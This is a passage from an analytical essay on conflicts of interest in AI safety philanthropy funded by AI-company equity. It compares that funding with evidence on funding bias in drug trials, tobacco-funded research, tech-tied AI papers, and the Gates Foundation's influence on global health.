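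If social ties softened criticism, people with many friends at a company would criticise it less than people with similar views and few friends there. Critics would also raise their concerns in private first and often never make them public. Social ties can also help scrutiny, because insiders know where to look for problems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public.

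### Crowding out other views

A large donor can make other views harder to hear without taking money from anyone who holds them. If a city has ten groups working on AI catastrophes and ten on discrimination by AI systems, and a donor pays for forty more on catastrophes, the groups working on discrimination stay the same size but fall from half of the total to a sixth. That matters a great deal when officials have time for only a dozen meetings.

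Actual displacement would be more serious. Researchers might leave one subject for better-paid jobs in another, or other donors might stay away because they assume the largest donor already provides enough money. Detecting this would require tracking the amount of work on the neglected subject rather than its share, which can fall simply because another subject has grown. AI ethics has kept its own donors, which makes complete displacement unlikely. Research on the Gates Foundation's networks in global health provides a longer record for comparison.

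### The "Moloch" argument

In March 2026, a member of the effective altruism movement described how several of these mechanisms combine in an essay about Anthropic's employees. Effective altruists came to rank AI safety among the most important causes, so some of them joined AI companies. Those companies became very valuable, which made their employees rich. The employees are now starting to give money away, often on the advice of organisations the movement built. Some of the recipients evaluate or oversee the companies whose shares pay for the grants.

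According to the essay, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business will do well, while groups that want the company to slow down or submit to outside authority will get little. This can happen without any donor intending it, as long as employees with similar information, friends and financial interests make broadly similar choices. Effective altruists usually ask whether a group is cost-effective, but that question can't correct the problem if donors' interests have already affected what people count as effective. The essay calls the result "Moloch", a name popularized by the blogger Scott Alexander for traps in which competitors each act sensibly but produce an outcome that nobody wants. Its author admits that the name fits loosely, because effective altruists mostly cooperate.

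The essay treats an institution as captured once its funding makes it less able to produce findings that threaten the funder, whether or not it ever has any such findings. This definition is so broad that it would cover almost any institute with one dominant donor, including one that publishes harsh criticism every month. It is closer to the ordinary meaning of a conflict of interest than to agenda capture.

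More usefully, the author made predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- The budget of METR, an independent evaluator, will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from government or from outside the industry.

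The author would admit being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic's operations.

The prediction about the growth of organisations that want binding limits is the most informative, although these organisations might also grow slowly because they are badly run. It would be stronger evidence if donors with AI equity avoided them while comparable donors without it did not. The 40% prediction is about the concentration of money and could come true even if the money influenced nobody's work. It also overlaps with the conditions for being wrong. If Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the money and the rest came from outside the industry, the prediction would be correct even though more than half of the funding came from outside.

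Counting Coefficient, the field's largest funder, as part of the industry would greatly change the total for industry funding. It could be classified either way, because its main donors made their fortune at Facebook but also invested early in Anthropic.

The essay also lists points that could weaken its argument. Governments are paying for AI safety institutes, and older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund the field. Funders may have internal safeguards that the author doesn't know about. Anthropic's employees disagree among themselves, and some may support groups that want to stop the company.

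### Influence or selection?

Muehlhauser's main reply to such criticism is that grantees often disagree with their funder and with one another. He says they sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies, and that Open Philanthropy had supported hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI poses any catastrophic risk. Organisations it funded also regularly proposed rules that almost all frontier AI companies seemed to oppose.

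This is good evidence against the idea that a grant buys obedience. It is weaker evidence of how common dissent is, because a few hundred people could represent a large or a small share of the money. A colleague of his later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, but it was a convenience sample, and it mistakenly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser thought such criticism happened too rarely. At least one important grantmaker therefore wanted more of it, but its rarity could also mean that grantees were holding back.

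An institute may agree with its donor because the donor influenced it, or because the donor selected it for views it already held. Suppose ten equally sized institutes are evenly divided over a law that would require outside tests of AI models. A donor who favours the law funds the five that support it, and they triple in size. No analyst has changed their mind or written anything insincere, but the law's supporters now have three times as many staff as its opponents.

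People's beliefs before they received money can help show whether it changed their views or went to people who already held them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the claim that AI companies invented warnings of catastrophe to help their business, noting that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

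Money therefore probably did not create the concern about AI. But people who are equally worried about extinction can disagree about whether to rely on voluntary testing, binding law or a halt to development. Donors with AI equity have the most at stake in that choice, and a survey about the size of the risk cannot show how their grants affect the choice.

Selection also calls for a different remedy. Disclosure and recusal rules address conflicts in individual decisions, and an institute that a donor chose for its honest opinions would not violate them. Selection distorts the range of institutes that exist, so correcting it requires donors who disagree with one another.

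### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also said it had weakened its safety pledges. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that this last accusation refers to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety.

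The criticism came from inside the field as well as outside it. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" the coalition. But in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that the centre had led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The heads of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and The Midas Project signed as individuals, as did Lawrence Lessig, the theorist of institutional corruption. The day after the statement appeared, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called Anthropic's communications "slimy" in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026).

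This refutes the strongest version of the argument about silence, that technology wealth has made the whole field afraid to attack a leading AI company. It is weaker evidence against the "Moloch" argument, whose author said that PauseAI, and possibly MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, could expect little money from Anthropic's employees. Such groups have less to lose by signing. Many other signatories were professors of subjects such as mathematics, law and philosophy, whose salaries probably do not depend on AI safety donors.

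Of the roughly ninety people named at the launch, none was listed as working at METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research, another evaluator. Worries about funding could explain their absence, but so could other reasons, and the list doesn't show which apply. Staff at these organisations may have disagreed with the statement or thought it unfair to single out one company. They may also think that public campaigns are incompatible with an evaluator's job, or that signing would endanger their access to Anthropic's models.

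Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that others who did not sign the statement agreed with it in private but feared for their relationships or future funding. This is what the renewal model and the social ties would predict. However, it is one person's report about people he did not name, and as the statement's organiser he had a reason to suggest that its support was wider than the signatures showed. People who are afraid to sign would also be reluctant to confirm his account publicly, so their silence is not evidence for or against it.

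## Does the source of funding change what researchers find?

In medicine, the source of funding does change what researchers find, at least when the funder sells the product under study. Medical researchers have shown this by comparing thousands of studies with different funders, without relying on anyone's account of their own motives. In AI, several teams have counted how many papers have ties to technology companies, but they have not established whether those ties change the papers' conclusions.

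### Drug trials

Sismondo (2021) describes the usual method in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Researchers gather trials of one type of drug, divide them by source of funding, and count how often the results in each group favour the drug. Drug trials suit this method because most declare their funding, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine.

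Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, brought many of these comparisons together in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), which drew on 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other trials favoured the drug, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored trials would.

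| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For side effects, it had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

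Poor methods do not explain the gap. Company-sponsored trials were about as good as others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and tracking them afterwards, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lexchin and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, had already reviewed 30 studies and found the same pattern. None of the 13 studies that examined methods found that company-funded research had worse methods.

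Lexchin and colleagues offered two other explanations. A company may test its drug against a poorly chosen alternative, and unwelcome results may go unpublished. A reader who checks a published trial for errors will miss both problems, because a trial against a weak alternative can still be carefully run. Companies could also get better results honestly by testing only their most promising drugs, but that would not explain why their conclusions match their own results less often.

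Newer research shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with both industry and other funders.

Economic studies of drugs are a closer parallel to policy research, because the analyst has to choose many of the assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* examined 89 such studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. All 54 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, while 13 of the other 35 were neutral or unfavourable. Of those 13, 11 were among the 19 studies of primary prevention, which means treating people before they develop heart disease. Only 2 were among the 16 studies of patients who already had it. This suggests that funding matters more where the evidence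 leaves more room for judgement.

However, industry-sponsored studies sometimes report smaller effects than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this in animal experiments, although the industry-sponsored studies' written conclusions still tended to be more favourable. The estimates may be smaller because a company needs accurate results to decide whether to pay for human trials. To predict the direction of a bias, researchers therefore need to know what the funder wants from the study.

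### The tobacco industry's research programmes

Tobacco companies influenced science largely through the questions they paid researchers to study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts how the companies responded to growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 the companies published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also created a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

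Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The council's lawyers often decided what to fund, and rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. They looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. In a 1990 court case in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

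Checking the papers individually would not have revealed this strategy, because a sound study of cancer biology doesn't show that the council refused to fund a study of smoking. The motive became public only when litigation in the 1990s uncovered internal documents. Nobody has comparable documents for AI philanthropy, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics.

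### Company ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science research faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. For faculty who had published on AI ethics, they also counted past jobs and student funding as ties, and 32 of the 33 with enough information had at least one. Of 17 articles in *Nature* and *Science* about AI's effects on society, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie.

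The figure of 32 out of 33 covers whole careers, including internships many years earlier, and leaves out 16 ethics authors whose records were incomplete. The figures are also not evidence that companies singled out ethicists for grants, since about 58% of ethics authors with known funding had received company money directly, the same share as among AI faculty in general.

Hagendorff and Meding searched the acknowledgements of papers by purely academic authors and found that between 15% and 20% mentioned a company. Papers from companies used words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "accountability" nearly as often as academic papers did. This is some evidence against the idea that companies avoid social issues, but counting words doesn't show whether a paper criticises a product or defends it.

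Three newer studies extend these counts. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers research on how computers process language, the field that produced chatbots. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) tracks the funding of papers at ten AI conferences. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers social media research, a neighbouring field.

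| Study | Sample | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 computer scientists with known funding | A company grant or award at any time | 52% |
| Hagendorff and Meding | Academic papers at three conferences, 2015–2019 | A company in the acknowledgements | 15–20% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 papers, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
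| Gnewuch and colleagues | Papers at ten conferences, 2018–2022 | Funding from a company | 10% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 papers on social media | Recent funding, collaboration or employment | 49% |

The shares vary so much partly because studies use different definitions, but the trend is clearer. Bosten and Kleinberg found company affiliations on more than a third of papers in 2024, compared with less than a quarter in every year from 2002 to 2018. Gnewuch and colleagues found that company funding rose from 4% of papers in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data.

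Researchers can also depend on companies without receiving money from them. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 language-processing conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model. Companies had made nearly all of these models. The team stressed that this reliance does not prove corporate capture.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closest to measuring an effect on the research itself. They sorted the social media papers into five topics and found that company ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring research that blames users. But the data cannot show whether companies changed what scientists study or supported scientists who already studied the topics the companies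 liked. The team left to future work whether ties alter findings within a topic.

### The seventeen authors of a policy proposal

In September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, seventeen researchers published a proposal titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The proposal listed only the researchers' universities and research institutes.

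Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the seventeen also had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others were co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl. In October 2024 the seventeen had added a note to the proposal saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the piece gave only their personal views, but the note did not name the companies.

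The seventeen do not appear to have published a direct reply to the criticism. Casper and colleagues thank two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, in their paper for discussing the issues. In July 2025 all seventeen and three other researchers published a follow-up that did list company roles, including positions at Meta, World Labs and Databricks. In it, they also urged governments to require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

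The original omission deprived legislators of information they needed to judge the proposal, but it does not show that the five changed what the proposal said. Twelve authors whom Casper and colleagues did not identify as having such ties also signed the proposal, which called for more transparency from AI developers and for early warning systems as well. Casper and colleagues want governments to regulate sooner, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in an argument for waiting, but anyone can check the affiliations they found.

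### What carries over to philanthropy

Policy research often lacks the measurable outcome of a drug trial, which is a reason to worry more about the influence of AI policy funders. But a philanthropic donor may not profit from any particular conclusion, unlike a trial sponsor who profits if the drug succeeds, and that is a reason to worry less.

A biased conclusion is harder to detect without a measurable outcome. If the statin studies are a guide, a funder with a financial interest could have more influence on policy papers than on trials.

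Medical studies generally compare company funding with all other funding, so foundations end up in the same comparison group as governments. Gnewuch and colleagues likewise combine non-profit and public funders. Because these studies treat foundation money as part of the baseline, they cannot show whether a foundation influences its grantees. The medical evidence therefore applies most directly to grants from AI companies, less directly to grants from donors with AI equity, and hardly at all to grants from donors with no financial interest in AI.

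Donors may also want different things. Suppose half of them make their grantees 20 percentage points more likely to support a law, and the other half make theirs 20 points less likely. A study that grouped all donors together would find no average effect, even though every donor had a large one.

### A study that researchers could run

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of AI policy research across philanthropic funders. Such a study could start with responses to government consultations, because institutes responding to the same consultation address the same question at about the same time. This makes their answers easier to compare than reports on different subjects.

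The researchers would record each institute's donors and each donor's share of its budget, but public records would not be enough. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public data had captured only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors. Donor-advised funds would create a similar problem in AI policy, so the researchers would need to ask institutes for their full donor lists and report how many refused.

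Before reading the responses, the researchers would write down which answer would benefit each donor financially and which the donor had publicly supported. This would stop opposing influences from cancelling out. It would also separate financial interest from conviction when they conflict, as they may for a shareholder who wants strict rules. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a review of research on diet drinks, offers a model because it distinguished papers funded by sweetener makers from those funded by competing industries and by everyone else. Three of the four papers funded by sweetener makers had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry funding, though four papers are too few for a precise estimate.

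Assistants would then score the responses without knowing who the funders were, with names and logos removed. One score would place each recommendation on a scale from voluntary commitments to binding limits. Another would rate how well the evidence supported it, because the medical research found that conclusions did not always agree with results.

Even a clear difference between donors' grantees might only mean that donors choose institutes that already agree with them. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same approach would work for institutes that gain or lose a donor. Suppose that support for mandatory testing falls from 60% to 45% of responses among institutes that gain a donor with AI equity, and from 60% to 55% among similar institutes that do not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

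(45 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −10 percentage points

The estimate would be misleading if the institutes were already changing their views before the grant, so the researchers would need several years of earlier responses.

Researchers would also need a large sample. A simple comparison needs roughly 200 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in drug trials (50% against 64%). The before-and-after version needs more, as does any sample with many responses from the same institute. AI policy may be too small a field for consultations alone to provide enough responses, in which case researchers could add reports and testimony on the same laws.

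The best time to begin scoring is before spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will become free to give away most of their shares. Scores for work published before then would provide a baseline. A baseline made later would be less reliable, because the coders would know which institutes had received the money.

Consultation responses would still leave out work that institutes abandoned. Private foundations publish the purposes of their grants, so researchers could list the reports that donors had paid for and see which never appeared. Some would have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a lead author changing jobs, so researchers would need to check whether reports on subjects that could cost the donor money went unpublished more often than the rest.

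## What did large donors do to the agenda of global health?

The Gates Foundation helped steer global health towards infectious diseases, new vaccines and programmes with measurable results. It also paid for much work that governments and drug companies had neglected. Researchers have studied its influence for almost two decades. Global health therefore has a much longer record than AI policy of what happens when one technology fortune becomes very important to a field that advises governments.

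### How the foundation became so influential

The Gates Foundation's money comes from Bill Gates's Microsoft fortune and from the investor Warren Buffett, who pledged in 2006 to give it his shares in Berkshire Hathaway. It gave away nearly $80 billion in its first 25 years, according to *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025). In 2024, only the United States and Germany gave more in health aid.

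The Gates Foundation could dominate some subjects because few others funded them. McNeil (2008) reported in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* that in the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research, and drug companies had largely abandoned the field. By early 2008, the foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research.

Grants are only part of the foundation's influence. It helped establish Gavi, which brings vaccines to poor countries, and the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and it has a seat on both boards. It also gave $328 million in advocacy and policy grants worldwide in 2023. The foundation's guidelines list several exceptions to the US ban on lobbying by private foundations, including one for proposals about programmes that the foundation funds jointly with others.

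The foundation also pays for the data that other funders use to set priorities. It set up the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington with a $105 million grant, and the institute is now a leading source of estimates of death and disability. Some scientists complained that the foundation was building its own version of the World Health Organization (WHO). The institute's director, Christopher Murray, replied that WHO came under pressure from its member countries and that his institute would be free of that pressure. This is an advantage, but a large grant from one donor makes the institute dependent on that donor.

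A later project shows why critics object to this emphasis on data and technology. In 2015, the foundation announced a $75 million, 20-year network that takes needle samples from children who have died, to find out what killed them. For *Navigating uncertainties of death* (2023), Suwalowska, Kingori and Parker interviewed 47 people about the technique. Many had high hopes for it, because causes of death in poor countries are often guessed. The researchers also warned that it could divert attention and resources from deeper problems in health systems.

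### Where the grants went

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, by McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), was the first detailed study of the foundation's health grants. They sorted the 1,094 global health grants that the foundation announced from 1998 to 2007, worth a total of $8.95 billion, by recipient, location, activity and disease.

| Recipient or purpose (categories overlap) | Share of the money |
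|---|---|
| The 20 largest recipients | 65% |
| HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis | 42% |
| Research and development, including basic science | 37% |
| Health-care delivery | 24% |
| Supplying drugs, vaccines and other products | 18% |
| Organisations based in low- and middle-income countries | 3% |
| Maternal health | 2% |

The foundation gave 47 grants worth $949 million to PATH, a nonprofit in its home city of Seattle. PATH's annual spending grew from less than $20 million to more than $150 million in about a decade. McCoy and colleagues asked whether such an organisation was still independent or had become the foundation's agent. They also found that the foundation seemed to choose grants largely through personal networks, and critics now say the same of AI safety funders.

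The study counted only the first recipient of each grant, although Gavi and the Global Fund pass much of their money on to poor countries. In a reply, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, malaria researchers called this a serious flaw that undermined the conclusions. They had a conflict of interest because they held major Gates grants, but they were right that the 3% figure greatly understates how much money reached poor countries. Their objection has less effect on the finding about diseases.

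It is harder to say whether those priorities were wrong. McCoy and colleagues cite an analysis which found that in 2005 the foundation, the World Bank, the US government and the Global Fund together spent $1,029 for each death from HIV/AIDS and $3.21 for each death from noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and diabetes. The foundation therefore shared this imbalance with public funders. Death counts are also an imperfect guide to where money will do the most good, because some diseases cost much less to prevent than others.

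In an editorial accompanying the study, The Lancet urged the foundation to match its grants more closely to the burden of disease and to explain its strategy openly. The foundation had declined the journal's invitation to respond to the study.

A donor's goals can also change what scientists work on within a single disease. Eradicating malaria means eliminating every form of it, so after the Gates Foundation adopted that goal, more attention went to a form common in Asia and South America. Scientists funded by the foundation were also drawing up the research plan for eradication, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*.

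### Advocacy in Europe

De Bengy Puyvallée and his co-authors used public records to study how the foundation deals with the governments of Britain, France and Germany. They call its approach "network diplomacy", because it cultivates ministers and funds the organisations that ministers listen to. From 2020 to 2023, its representatives met British ministers or the most senior civil servants at least 37 times, including eight meetings with the prime minister.

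The study also examined 261 advocacy and policy grants, worth roughly $400 million, to 114 organisations in the three countries between 2007 and 2024. Most had broad aims, such as increasing support for foreign aid, but others were more specific. The British think tank ODI received two grants totalling $12 million to find and publicise success stories about development. Newspapers including *The Guardian*, *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* received money for reporting on development and health.

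In each country, one group appears to be the foundation's main advocacy partner. The French group, Focus 2030, gets more than 90% of its budget from the foundation. The German group, DSW, got more than a quarter of its budget from the foundation in 2021, and the head of the foundation's Berlin office sits on DSW's board.

These records show access and dependence, but de Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show how far the foundation directed anyone's decisions. Several large donor countries have cut their aid budgets since 2023 despite the foundation's advocacy, so its influence has limits.

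Interviews can show more directly what grantees experience. *Private capital in a public field* (Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 people in German global health about the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation. One said that an organisation facing the loss of 20 jobs will take the money and "swallow critique". Another thought that a group that gets more than half its funding from one source becomes "some kind of sock puppet". Both worked in the private sector, so they may have been describing organisations other than their own.

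A government official described a circular arrangement in which the foundation funds the Global Fund, the Global Fund funds campaign groups, and those groups ask governments for more money. Academics complained that work on health systems and patients' rights had been pushed aside. But a representative of one foundation said that offices abroad mostly opened because governments had asked for them. Others credited the foundations with bringing together people who rarely spoke to one another.

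Eleven interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and a study of self-censorship will tend to miss the people who censor themselves most. The researchers approached 29 people, including nine in government and nine at foundations, but only two from each of those groups took part. Several who declined feared that readers would identify them or that taking part would harm them professionally.

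### Arata Kochi's memo

In late 2007, Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, sent a memo about the Gates Foundation to WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan. He called the foundation's money crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". He wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" because their research funding was linked. Each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he said, so independent reviewers were increasingly hard to find.

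The New York Times published extracts from the memo in February 2008. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, denied that the foundation held scientists captive and said it encouraged outside review. A WHO spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department. Kochi had lost an earlier job running WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors. That may have given him a grievance, but it also suggests that criticising donors could damage a career.

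Kochi's main example was a treatment called IPTi, in which babies receive a dose of an old malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they are ill. A trial in Tanzania found in 2001 that it cut malaria cases by 59%. *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy* (Oliveira Cruz and Walt, 2012) describes how the foundation then funded a consortium to test it elsewhere. The consortium included researchers, WHO staff and the foundation itself, and it had a unit inside WHO to prepare its evidence for WHO's reviewers.

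The consortium expected to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005, but the later trials were less impressive. Across all of them, the treatment cut cases by about 30%. WHO's expert group cautiously approved it in 2006, then withdrew its approval in October 2007 after new results showed severe adverse reactions. The foundation had meanwhile commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine, which concluded in 2008 that the treatment deserved further investment. WHO's experts endorsed it in April 2009.

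Kochi was largely right about the process. For *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018) interviewed 29 people involved in this decision and a later one. Many thought WHO should never have joined a consortium whose evidence it would have to judge. Several saw the foundation's separate review as irritating or even as undermining WHO.

His argument about the treatment was weaker. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that wide use could prevent about 6 million malaria cases and save tens of thousands of lives a year in Africa. Yet *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment* reports that by 2021 only Sierra Leone was using it on a large scale. The foundation's money and WHO's endorsement were not enough to persuade other governments to do the same.

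WHO later considered a treatment that gives young children monthly doses during the malaria season. The foundation had also funded the research behind this treatment, but WHO recommended it in 2012 with little conflict. The researchers had not formed a consortium with a policy target, and WHO had by then set up a new advisory committee with clear terms of reference.

The evidence was also stronger, with a 75% reduction in cases across the trials, so better procedures were only part of the reason. But the donor's money alone cannot explain the fight over IPTi, because the same donor paid for both. Combining the funder, the researchers and the judge in one body probably made the fight worse.

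Kochi's broader claim about a cartel rests mostly on testimony. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, told McNeil that Gates-financed policy groups suffered from "stomach-churning group think", but blamed the foundation's malaria chief for it. Yamada called Attaran's description of her unfair. A better test would be to count how often scientists with Gates grants reviewed one another's work.

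### The foundation's shares in Coca-Cola

The Gates Foundation invests its endowment to pay for future grants, and some of those investments could conflict with its health work. In *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011) examined the shareholdings, directors and grants of five large US foundations. In mid-2010, the Gates Foundation held shares worth $620 million in McDonald's, $510 million in Coca-Cola and $350 million in a Coca-Cola bottler. About half of its share portfolio was in Berkshire Hathaway, whose largest shareholding was Coca-Cola.

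The foundation also gave $7.5 million to a project that helped farmers in developing countries grow mangoes and passion fruit for Coca-Cola's juices. It was helping a company it partly owned find suppliers, while giving less than 3% of its health money to chronic diseases, including some that sugary drinks make more common. The farmers may still have benefited, and Stuckler and colleagues said they could not tell whether the financial ties had affected any decision.

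The foundation's published policies address part of the criticism. Bill and Melinda Gates said they considered the foundation's values as well as profit when instructing its investment managers, and they ruled out tobacco shares. Staff with a personal conflict had to disclose it and step aside from the grant. But the staff rules did not cover the endowment, which gives the institution itself a conflict of interest. Staff also did not have to disclose their shares in Berkshire Hathaway or Microsoft.

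A funder with AI equity can have a much larger conflict. The Gates Foundation owned 3.19% of Berkshire, which gave it an indirect interest in about $320 million of Coca-Cola shares. Adding its direct holdings in Coca-Cola and the bottler gives:

$510 million + $350 million + $320 million = $1.18 billion

These shares made up about 4% of the foundation's endowment of roughly $30 billion. If a tax on sugary drinks had cut their value by a tenth, the foundation would have lost about 0.4% of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. A law that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $22 billion, or nearly a tenth of its assets.

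The subject of the grants also matters, because most of the Gates Foundation's health work concerned infections that have little to do with soft drinks, whereas an AI safety funder may be paying people to test or regulate the company it owns. A closer parallel is the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which campaigned against smoking while most of its endowment was in Johnson & Johnson, a leading maker of products that help people quit. Policies against smoking therefore served both its mission and its investment. A shareholder in a frontier AI company could be in the same position if strict rules kept out smaller rivals.

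A funder that sells its shares can still give people reason to doubt its neutrality. The Gates Foundation sold large holdings in five drug companies in 2009, yet some people Gerdkamp and colleagues interviewed said it had defended drug patents during the COVID-19 pandemic. The foundation may have had other drug investments by then, but it could also have defended patents out of conviction. Madureira Lima and Galea note that Gates believes patents encourage companies to develop new medicines.

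### What the money achieved

The foundation's defenders can argue that it funded work on diseases that had previously attracted little money. McCoy and colleagues cite an estimate that it supplied about a fifth of all research funding for neglected diseases. Its reputation for favouring new technology is only partly fair, since 42% of its early health grants paid for care or for access to drugs, vaccines and other products.

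The campaign against polio is one of the largest successes the foundation has supported. *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa* credits the campaign with reducing the burden of the disease by 99% and sparing about 20 million people from paralysis. The foundation shares the credit with governments, the service club Rotary International and others, who began the work in 1988, a decade before the earliest grants in McCoy's study. But it has become essential to eradicating the disease. In 2020, it paid for around 35% of the campaign's budget, according to *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems’ resilience*.

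Governments are also leaving larger funding gaps. The Global Fund raised only $11.34 billion of the $18 billion it wanted for 2027–2029, and *African leaders and regional institutions need to take the bull by the horns* (2026) reports that government cuts have put more pressure on foundations. Someone who worries about the Gates Foundation's power might still not want it to spend less. According to KFF's *Meet the world's most powerful doctor*, delegates from WHO's member countries told Politico they weren't particularly concerned about Gates's influence, although some campaigners and academics were. Others feared that he might one day take his money elsewhere.

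Much of the dispute is about what would have happened without the foundation. McCoy and colleagues use the example of rotavirus, which kills hundreds of thousands of children through diarrhoea. A donor can pay for a vaccine, or for clean water and sanitation, which would also prevent many other diseases. Critics have good reasons to prefer water and sanitation, but a vaccine grant did not necessarily take money away from those projects. If Gates had kept his fortune, most of it would probably not have gone to them.

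That defence is weaker when the foundation influences how governments spend money, because taxpayers' money would have existed anyway. In 2011, for example, the foundation promised to match any increase in Germany's contribution to Gavi. A foundation representative told Gerdkamp and colleagues that Germany would have been less committed to global health without the foundation's persistence. If Germany took the extra money from other parts of its aid budget, the foundation changed public priorities as well as adding its own money, whereas extra money from outside the aid budget was simply a gain for global health.

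### How far the comparison with AI holds

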